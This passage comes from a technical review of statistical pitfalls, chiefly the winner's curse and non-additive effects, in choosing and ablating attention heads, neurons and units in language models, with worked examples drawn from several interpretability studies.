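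Predicting random ablations well doesn't guarantee good predictions for a deliberately chosen set. Suppose every regression example removes a random 10% of components. When one head of the redundant pair in the table is removed, the other is also missing only a tenth of the time, so each head gets a score of about 0.1 logits. That is better than the zero each would get from single ablation, but the two scores add up to only 0.2 logits, while ablating both heads removes 1.0.

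### Searching for a set of heads

Li and colleagues avoid adding up scores by measuring whole sets. Each of their artificial prompts contains 200 letters, a mixture of Bs and Cs, followed by 50 As and a request to choose between two words, such as "various" and "successful". Neither word is correct. The quantity of interest is the count effect, which is how much the logit difference between the words changes when the number of Bs rises from 50 to 150. To find the heads in Pythia-410M that produce it, they use three steps:

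1. Rank all 384 heads by how much their direct contribution to the logit difference changes with the count, and keep 192.
2. Intervene on each of these heads separately, and keep 48.
3. Start with an empty set and keep adding the head that most improves the score of the whole set, up to 12 heads.

The last step is a greedy search. It scores each set by the average of two quantities. Write Δ for the count effect, Δₐ for what remains of it after zeroing the set, and Γ for the change in the logit difference after replacing the heads' outputs with their averages from prompts with the other count. Then

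removal = 1 − |Δₐ|/|Δ|

recovery = 1 − |Δ − Γ|/|Δ|

with recovery averaged over both directions of replacement. If the count effect is 2 logits and zeroing the set leaves 0.4, removal is 0.8. If the replacement moves the output by 1.5 or by 2.5, recovery is 0.75 either way. Removal alone would not be enough, because zeroing heads could weaken the count effect simply by disrupting the model.

In the opening example, this search would not add head B after head A, because ablating B has no further effect once A is ablated. It can still miss a redundant pair, because adding either head alone does not improve the score.

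Li and colleagues also derive how far single scores can stand in for a joint measurement. Let F be the sum of the heads' direct contributions to the count effect. If the actual effects of zeroing and replacing the set all lie within ε of F, the set's score differs by at most ε/|Δ| from

1 − |Δ − F|/|Δ|

The contributions of a good set therefore add up to the count effect, rather than being as large as possible. The bound is much looser when the count effect is small. The count effect was 0.24 logits when all the Bs came first and 3.18 when the letters were in random order, so an ε of 0.1 could change the score by 0.42 in the first case but only by 0.03 in the second. The theorem doesn't give the size of ε, so finding it requires running the joint intervention.

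On 500 sampled sets for each ordering, the summed contributions correlated at 0.84 to 0.92 with the effect of zeroing the set, a much closer agreement than Nadaf found. One likely reason is that Li and colleagues changed only what the heads write at the last token, while Nadaf patched a component's output at every token, which disturbs much more of the later computation.

The sets that the search found were small for some orderings and not for others:

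| Order of the letters | Heads in the set | Count effect removed | Removed by random sets of the same size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bs first | 1 | 90.6% | 2.0% |
| Cs first | 12 | 65.5% | 4.3% |
| Alternating | 3 | 91.6% | 6.1% |
| Random | about 7 | 86.6% | 6.9% |

The random sets had the same number of heads in each layer, so depth doesn't explain the difference. But most of the success did not depend on the joint search. Choosing the same number of heads by their individual sensitivity to the counts removed slightly more of the count effect in every ordering. The joint search did better on recovery, by 8 to 11 percentage points in three of the orderings. With eight heads in every set, the joint search's combined score was 0.01 to 0.04 higher.

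Only the random ordering uses different prompts for choosing and testing heads, so the other three rows are not held-out measurements. Li and colleagues did test all four sets on other numbers of Bs and Cs, where removal was 4 to 8 points lower. Selection may have inflated the original figures by that much, or the heads may matter a little less at other counts.

A set chosen for one ordering often failed on another. With eight heads, recovery on a different ordering ranged from −0.84 to 0.89. A negative value means the replacement gave a worse match than no intervention.

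More surprisingly, some heads chosen on these artificial prompts also mattered for ordinary language. In this test, the model read 16 short reports, such as "the item is open" or "the item is not closed", and answered yes or no to whether one state had more support than the other. The reports used both words equally often, so the model could not find the answer by counting words. Pythia-410M was right 77% of the time. Zeroing eight heads chosen on artificial prompts with yes-or-no answers lowered its accuracy by 8.2 points, compared with 0.8 for random sets. Zeroing eight heads chosen on language prompts lowered it by 15.2 points.

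Selection did not inflate those figures, because the test used new topics and new wording. The figures are still hard to interpret, because both tasks end in a yes or a no. The shared heads may weigh evidence or may only help write the answer, and Li and colleagues say they cannot tell which.

### More candidates and more luck

A search over sets has far more candidates than a search over heads. There are about 70 billion ways to choose 12 heads from 48. A greedy search measures only 510 sets, but it picks the best-scoring one at every step, so it still favours sets that look better than they are because of measurement error.

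Suppose that none of the 48 heads has any effect, that effects add up, and that the errors are independent with standard error s. The set of 12 heads with the highest total score is then the 12 with the largest errors. Its total averages about 15s, so with s = 0.1, 12 heads with no effect would appear to have a combined effect of 1.5 logits. The total for a set fixed in advance has a standard error of about 3.5s, so the selected set's total is 4.3 standard errors too high. The score of the best single head would be only 2.2 standard errors too high.

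The figure would be about 6.7 if the 70 billion sets had independent errors. It is lower here because sets that share heads also share errors. Interactions make the errors of overlapping sets less alike, so a search that measures every set jointly could suffer more from the winner's curse than this example suggests. Joint measurement accounts for effects that don't add up, but the sampling error remains if the search uses the same prompts throughout.

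Greedy search may also miss the best set. Li and colleagues prove that it comes close under certain conditions, including that adding a head never makes the set worse. But with the score they use, 17% to 31% of the additions they checked did make it worse. In groups of eight heads, where they could test every possible set, the greedy choice still came within 0.02 to 0.04 of the best score.

### Editing weights instead of removing components

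An edit can remove part of what a component does and leave the rest. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SWEET*, used such edits to stop models from being misled by irrelevant information in mathematics problems. For each model, they collected 20 problems that it solved correctly, but got wrong after they added an irrelevant condition. The difference between the activations in the two versions, averaged and rescaled, gives a direction d of length 1. A component's score is the average size of its output along d. For the components they choose, they replace the output weights W with

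W′ = (I − ddᵀ)W

which removes everything the component writes along d and leaves the rest of its output unchanged. They use two such directions. The one for MLP neurons comes from the tokens where the irrelevant condition changes the model's predictions most, and the one for attention heads comes from whole solutions.

They decided how many components to edit by testing several proportions on 100 problems, each with and without an irrelevant condition. To limit overfitting, they chose the same proportions for all five models. For neurons, the best choice was the top 25% of those with positive scores. For heads, editing 25% or 100% of those with positive scores gave the same accuracy, and they edited all of them. The choice of heads therefore depended only on whether each score was positive, not on its rank.

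On other problems, average accuracy rose from 53.7% to 65.5% with irrelevant conditions and from 65.2% to 67.2% without them. So finding the responsible components can help with editing, despite the result for causal tracing. An important difference is that Fu and colleagues' scores measure exactly what the edit removes, while causal tracing measures something only loosely related to rewriting a fact.

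The effects of their edits did not add up either. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the neuron edit raised accuracy on the problems with irrelevant conditions by 12.9 points, and the head edit raised it by 9.5. Both edits together raised it by 15.4 points, less than the 22.4-point sum of the separate gains.

### Edits that look harmless

Researchers usually want an edit that changes one behaviour and leaves the others alone, so they may test several edits and keep the one that does the least damage. The winner's curse then tends to make them underestimate that edit's damage, because an edit is more likely to be chosen when noise lowers its measured damage.

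Suppose ten edits all work equally well and each lowers general accuracy by 2 percentage points. A researcher tests them on 400 questions, and each edit changes whether the answer is right on about 9% of the questions. The standard error of the measured harm is then √(0.09/400), or 1.5 points. If the errors are independent, the edit with the least measured harm will appear to raise accuracy by 0.3 points on average. If the researcher instead accepts any edit with a measured harm below 1 point, about a quarter of such edits will pass, even though their true harm is 2 points.

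Choosing the edit with the highest measured benefit minus harm tends to overstate its benefit and understate its harm. With ten equally good edits and standard errors of 2 points for benefit and 1.5 points for harm, the chosen edit's benefit will look about 2.5 points too large on average, and its harm about 1.4 points too small. Fu and colleagues chose proportions in a similar way, by averaging accuracy on problems with and without irrelevant conditions, but they report results on different problems. In those results, the Llama model's accuracy on the original version of one benchmark fell from 73.5% to 71.3%, even though its average over five benchmarks rose. They tested only mathematics, so effects on other abilities are unknown.

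Predicting side effects before intervening would avoid choosing by noisy measurements of harm. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, tried this with 300 features in each of four models. Duan steered with each feature and measured its stability and collateral. Stability is how consistently the change in the logits points in one direction across texts. Collateral is the number of features in a later layer that move noticeably, divided by the size of the change in the logits. Duan then fit a regression to predict both from properties that can be computed without steering, such as how many other features point in similar directions.

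Duan then used the regression to pick features it had not seen, and steered with them on fresh text. The table compares those it predicted to be clean with those it predicted to be messy:

| Model | Stability, clean | Stability, messy | Collateral, clean | Collateral, messy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.61 | 0.54 | 3.49 | 4.01 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
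| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.28 |

Both differences were statistically significant only in GPT-2 small. In Pythia-70M, only stability improved significantly, and in the two larger models, only collateral did. That improvement was about a quarter in Llama but only 4% in Gemma. The table also exaggerates the method's benefit by comparing opposite ends of the ranking. In GPT-2 small, the clean features were 0.03 more stable than randomly chosen ones, less than half the gap between clean and messy features.

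Duan chose these features without using any measurement of their own side effects, so the winner's curse does not make those effects look smaller than they are. But collateral is only a proxy for harm. Steering could move few other features and still ruin the model's arithmetic, or move many without affecting anything users care about.

### Measuring the planned intervention

Shrinkage and held-out prompts reduce or remove the effect of sampling error on the quantity a researcher measures. They don't let the researcher infer a steering effect from a correlation, or a joint effect from separate effects. For the six heads in the sycophancy study, adding up the separate effects would overstate the joint effect by a factor of four to six, even if each were measured perfectly.

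Measuring the joint effect of zeroing a set of heads takes little computation, because it requires one forward pass per prompt, however many heads are in the set. Zeroing random sets with the same number of heads in each layer as the chosen set, on the same prompts, would show how much of the effect depends on which heads the researcher chose.

A researcher with several candidate sets can measure the joint effect of each, shrink those estimates, and then measure the winner again on new prompts. For an edit, the last measurement should use the exact edit at full strength and include new questions on the abilities the edit should not change.

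## How chosen components have held up on fresh prompts

Researchers can measure the winner's curse directly by choosing components on one set of prompts, testing them on another, and comparing their effects on the two sets. But most of the studies below report only the effect on the fresh prompts, usually beside the effect of randomly chosen components.

### Little sampling error, but doubtful specificity

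In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Juli Huang tested GPT-2 small on 200 sequences, each made of four common words, a full stop and the first three words again, so that the correct next word was the fourth. Huang zeroed each of the model's 144 attention heads in turn on half of the sequences and chose the five heads that most lowered the log-probability of the correct word. On the other half, zeroing one of these heads lowered it by 0.412 nats on average, equivalent to cutting the word's probability by about a third. This figure averages five separate effects, so it does not show what zeroing all five heads together would do.

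As controls, Huang used 1,000 random sets of five heads, which averaged 0.029 nats, and 1,000 sets from the same layers as the chosen heads, which averaged 0.051 nats. No control set matched the chosen five.

The paper does not print the five heads' effect on the half used to choose them, although the released files include it. The agreement between the halves gives a rough estimate. In the normal model used earlier, a component's scores on two independent samples of equal size share the true effect and differ only in their errors. Their covariance is τ² and each has a variance of τ² + s², so

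correlation between halves = τ²/(τ² + s²)

The correlation between the heads' scores on the two halves of the data is also the fraction of a high score that is real on average. Huang found a rank correlation of 0.974 across the 144 heads, which implies that only about 2.6% of a high score was luck. The five chosen heads scored 0.412 nats on the held-out half, so they would have scored about 0.412/0.974 = 0.423 nats on the first half, an overstatement of 0.011. The 95% interval for the held-out score, 0.353 to 0.474, is much wider than that overstatement. The calculation treats a rank correlation as an ordinary one and assumes normally distributed effects, so it gives only the rough size of the winner's curse. All 200 sequences also have the same format, so the split cannot reveal an error that comes from the format.

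*Sanity Checks for Attention Surgery* (2026) classifies head effects as reliable at much lower correlations between halves, down to 0.6. At 0.6, luck would account for about 40% of a high score from one half and 25% of a high score averaged over both halves.

A more serious doubt is that Huang's five heads may not matter for copying in particular. Huang also zeroed them while GPT-2 small did simple addition. The model got none of the sums right, so its accuracy could not fall, but the log-probability of the right answer fell by about 0.27 nats, two thirds as much as on the copying task. The drop was 0.139 nats larger on copying, and about 8% of the random sets had a difference at least that large. When Huang repeated the experiment with 500 prompts per task, the difference was only 0.056 nats, and 27% of the random sets matched or exceeded it. Four of the five original heads are in the first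 two layers, so they may supply something that many tasks need.

In DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of the model, the chosen heads had a held-out effect of 0.586 nats, and the difference between the tasks was 0.492. No random set matched either figure, so the evidence for specificity was much stronger there.

### Stable scores for the wrong thing

In *What Does a Bias Head Measure?*, Alam (2026) found that the scores were stable but the chosen heads had none of the expected effect. Alam reproduced a method for locating heads responsible for social bias. The models answered questions such as whether men or women are more trustworthy, and an answer counted as unfair if it picked a group and fair if it declined to. Each head was scored separately on unfair and fair answers, based on how strongly its output pointed along a reference direction. Using 60 questions, Alam chose the ten heads that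 ranked in the top 20 for unfair answers but not for fair ones, then zeroed them on 80 other questions.

The scores had a reliability of about 0.95, so sampling error was small. But zeroing the heads did not make the answers fairer: the share of unfair answers rose from 76.2% to 77.5% in Qwen-2.5-7B and from 70.8% to 79.5% in Llama-3.1-8B. The original description of the method is ambiguous, so Alam also tried heads chosen under another reading. This raised the share to 87.3% in Qwen. In Llama the measured share fell by 12.7 points, but 31% of the answers no longer fitted either category, so Alam attributed the fall to damage and excluded the result.

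The test could detect effects of this size. When Alam chose heads the same way for fair answers and zeroed them, 8 fair answers became unfair in Qwen and 13 in Llama, and no unfair answers became fair. To find out what the scores measured, Alam asked the same questions with four different instructions. The choice of instruction explained 64% of the variance in the chosen heads' scores. More questions would have made such scores more precise but no better as a guide to bias. However, the original work used 2,516 questions to choose heads, so Alam cannot rule out that the smaller sample missed a real effect.

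### What a comparison with random components shows

Khan, P and Shaik (2026), in *Deneb-Vritra*, studied Laya, a 421-million-parameter model that answers a question about a text by choosing among several options, each with a short name and a description. They moved the names onto the wrong descriptions and counted how often the model followed the name instead of the description, which they call the name shortcut.

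They ranked the 448 heads of a fine-tuned version of Laya by mean ablation on 80 questions, in which the options were departments or topics. They then ablated the top-ranked heads on 160 questions where the options were types of hardware failure or sentiment. The random figures are averages over five sets of heads:

| Heads ablated | Shortcut rate, top-ranked heads | Shortcut rate, random heads | Accuracy with original names, top-ranked heads |
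|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 75.0% | 90.3% |
| 1 | 70.6% | 74.5% | 90.3% |
| 3 | 72.5% | 72.7% | 90.3% |
| 10 | 66.9% | 73.6% | 87.5% |
| 20 | 65.0% | 72.5% | 87.2% |
| 40 | 40.6% | 70.0% | 74.7% |
| 80 | 29.4% | 66.8% | 41.9% |

Ablating the top ten heads lowered the shortcut rate by 8.1 points, compared with 1.4 for random heads. This was a modest success, well short of the 20 points Khan and colleagues had predicted. Ablating the top 40 or 80 heads lowered the rate much more but also made the model worse at ordinary questions. Ablating 80 random heads left its accuracy at 85.2%, so the top-ranked heads evidently do much more than read names.

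A comparison like this shows that the ranking is better than chance, but not how far the original scores were too high. In the earlier example with 1,000 components and s = 2τ, the ten chosen components have an average score of 5.96τ but an average true effect of 1.19τ. The true averages of random sets of ten are centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 0.32τ. On fresh prompts, the chosen ten would therefore beat almost every random set, even though their original scores were five times their true effect on average. They would beat the random sets by the same margin if those scores had been exactly right.

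The comparison also needs fresh prompts, because the highest-scoring components would beat random sets on the selection prompts even if no component had any effect.

To measure the winner's curse, researchers need the effect of the same components on both the selection prompts and fresh prompts. Those who rank heads by ablation already have each head's effect on the selection prompts and only need to report it. For a set of heads, they would also need to ablate the whole set together on the selection prompts, which takes one more run per prompt. The heads from Erramilli's staged search, and those Li and colleagues carried over to ordinary language, also beat their controls on fresh prompts. This is good evidence that those heads matter, but it doesn't show how large the error in their original scores was.

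### When the random control catches up

The margin of chosen components over random ones depends on how many components researchers remove. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) looked for units that respond to grammar in seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters. A unit here is one number in a layer's output, and each model has between about 68,000 and 131,000 of them.

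They studied 67 grammatical phenomena, such as agreement between subject and verb, with 1,000 pairs of sentences for each. One sentence in each pair is grammatical and the other is not. They used 500 pairs to find the units whose activity differed most between the two kinds of sentence. They then zeroed those units and used the other 500 pairs to measure how often the model gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability. The table shows the average fall in accuracy, in percentage points:

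| Share of units zeroed | Chosen units | Random units | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5.34 | 0.97 | 4.37 |
| 1% | 7.61 | 1.68 | 5.93 |
| 5% | 15.17 | 12.72 | 2.45 |

Zeroing the top-scoring 0.5% of units did more than five times as much damage as zeroing the same number at random, but for the top 5% the damage was only a fifth greater. Zeroing thousands of random units probably disrupts the model so much that the choice of units matters less, so the narrower margin doesn't show that the scores of the top 5% were especially inflated.

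The gap between chosen and random units also depended on the ablation value. When Kryvosheieva and colleagues set the top 1% of units to a single average activation instead of zero, accuracy fell by 7.88 points, but ablating random units the same way lowered it by 5.82. For the same chosen units, the gap shrank from about 6 points to 2.

Kryvosheieva and colleagues chose units by their activity, not by the effect of ablating them, so their study has no selection-set effect. They checked how stable the choice was by splitting the pairs in half, and 63% to 95% of the units chosen on one half were also chosen on the other, depending on the phenomenon. But the phenomena with the most stable units did not have significantly larger ablation effects. The effects varied between models, from an average fall of 0.8 points in DeepSeek-LLM-7B to 20.9 in Gemma-3-4B.

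A single random set can be a misleading control when the sets vary widely. Alam drew ten random sets of heads for each model, matched by layer to the chosen heads. Among the sets that didn't produce too many broken answers, the share of unfair answers ranged from 64.1% to 100% in Qwen and from 60.3% to 88.6% in Llama. The same chosen heads could have looked much better or much worse than random depending on which set was drawn.

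### Effects on both sets of prompts

In Khan and colleagues' results, ablating Laya's top-ranked head lowered the shortcut rate by 8.8 points on the 80 questions used for ranking and by 4.4 points on the 160 held-out questions. The winner's curse could explain why the effect halved, but each figure is a net change of only seven answers, so the 4.4-point difference between them has a standard error of at least 3.5 points. The held-out questions also have different kinds of options, and the head may matter less for those.

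The top ten heads' separate effects on the selection questions add up to about 54 points, while their joint effect on the held-out questions was 8.1. Comparing these two figures would be a mistake, because selection may explain only part of the gap. The questions also changed, and the heads' effects are not additive, so both of these may contribute.

A much larger effect in the same model held up well. Before each option, Laya's input has a marker token, from which the model reads that option's score. Khan and colleagues blocked attention from each marker to the name of its option, in windows of four layers at a time. The best window was layers 16 to 19:

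| Questions | Shortcut rate before | Shortcut rate after | Share of the shortcut removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | 58.8% | 11.2% | 81% |
| Held-out | 75.0% | 18.8% | 75% |

The effect was larger in percentage points on the held-out questions, where there was more of the shortcut to remove, but slightly smaller as a share of the shortcut. The theory predicts a loss this small when choosing among 13 windows with an effect this large. Luck has much more influence on a ranking of 448 heads that each change at most a few answers in 80.

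In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) reports a less successful replication. The study tested whether a model reuses the computation that produced its answer when it explains that answer. Each multiple-choice question came with a hint that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. In Qwen3-1.7B, the hint raised the share of answers naming that option by 68 percentage points, but fewer than 2% of the explanations mentioned the hint.

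Eftekharizadeh scored 476 components by how much they contributed to the hint's effect on the start of the explanation. On one subset of questions, the top 24 recovered 2.42 times as much of the effect as random components of the same types from the same layers. On an independent subset, the ratio was 1.85, below the minimum of 2 that Eftekharizadeh had set in advance. The effect was also 0.57 times its standard deviation, below the required 2.

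The advantage over random components fell by two fifths, from 142% to 85%. The winner's curse could explain this drop, but so could the random components happening to do better on the second subset. If Eftekharizadeh ranked the components again on that subset, 1.85 is also too high. That ratio is still well above 1, so failing the check means that the evidence was too weak to trust, not that the components had no effect.

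Changing the outcome measure made more difference than changing the questions. In earlier work with a different hint, the top 24 components recovered 91% of the hint's effect on the answer, or 2.85 times as much as random components. When Eftekharizadeh measured the effect over the whole sequence instead of at one position, the ratio fell to 1.28.

Small effects can disappear on fresh data even when components weren't ranked by effect. In Llama-3.2-1B, Eftekharizadeh erased a direction in the activations that encoded which option the hint named. On a scale where changing the hint itself counts as 1, the effect was 0.0018 on the selection questions, with an interval that excluded zero, and −0.0006 on the test questions, with an interval that included zero. Eftekharizadeh had chosen the layer by how well the direction could predict the activations, not by this effect. But anyone who examines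 several small effects is likely to find one that looks significant by luck.

Replication results should be reported separately from the original result. In *Borrowed Geometry* (2026), a study of the 31-billion-parameter model Gemma 4, ablating one head did 3.2 times as much damage as ablating a control head. The ratio averaged 1.82 over five training runs of the task-specific part of the system, but those five include the original run, and the other four average only about 1.5. Including the original run makes the ratio appear to fall by 1.4 instead of 1.7. Neither figure is a clean measure of the winner's curse, because the replications used new training runs, not new prompts, and the head ranked only fourth of 32 in its layer.

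### Controls that repeat the selection

Random components are an easy control to beat because they have not been selected or fitted. In Llama-3.2-3B, Eftekharizadeh found that erasing the direction that encoded the hint had a clearly larger effect than erasing a random direction with similar statistical properties. As a harder control, Eftekharizadeh scrambled the labels for the option each hint named and fitted a direction in the same way. Erasing that direction reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect, so most of the apparent effect did not depend on the hint's content.

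*Characterize Then Distill* (2026) applies a similar idea to a ranking of 1,600 heads, where some heads would rank at the top even if none mattered. The method takes each head's importance for the decision under study and subtracts its importance on a baseline set of null events. As a check, the paper treats half of the null events as real and compares them with the other half. This comparison identified no important heads, so the method does not readily find them where there are none.

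A control of this kind can also indicate the size of the winner's curse. If researchers rank the heads on scrambled data and record the top scores on the same prompts, they learn how high a score can get by chance alone. In the earlier example of 144 heads with no effect, this was about 0.26 logits. But subtracting that amount from the score of a head with a wide lead would lower it far too much, so the head's effect on fresh prompts is a better guide.
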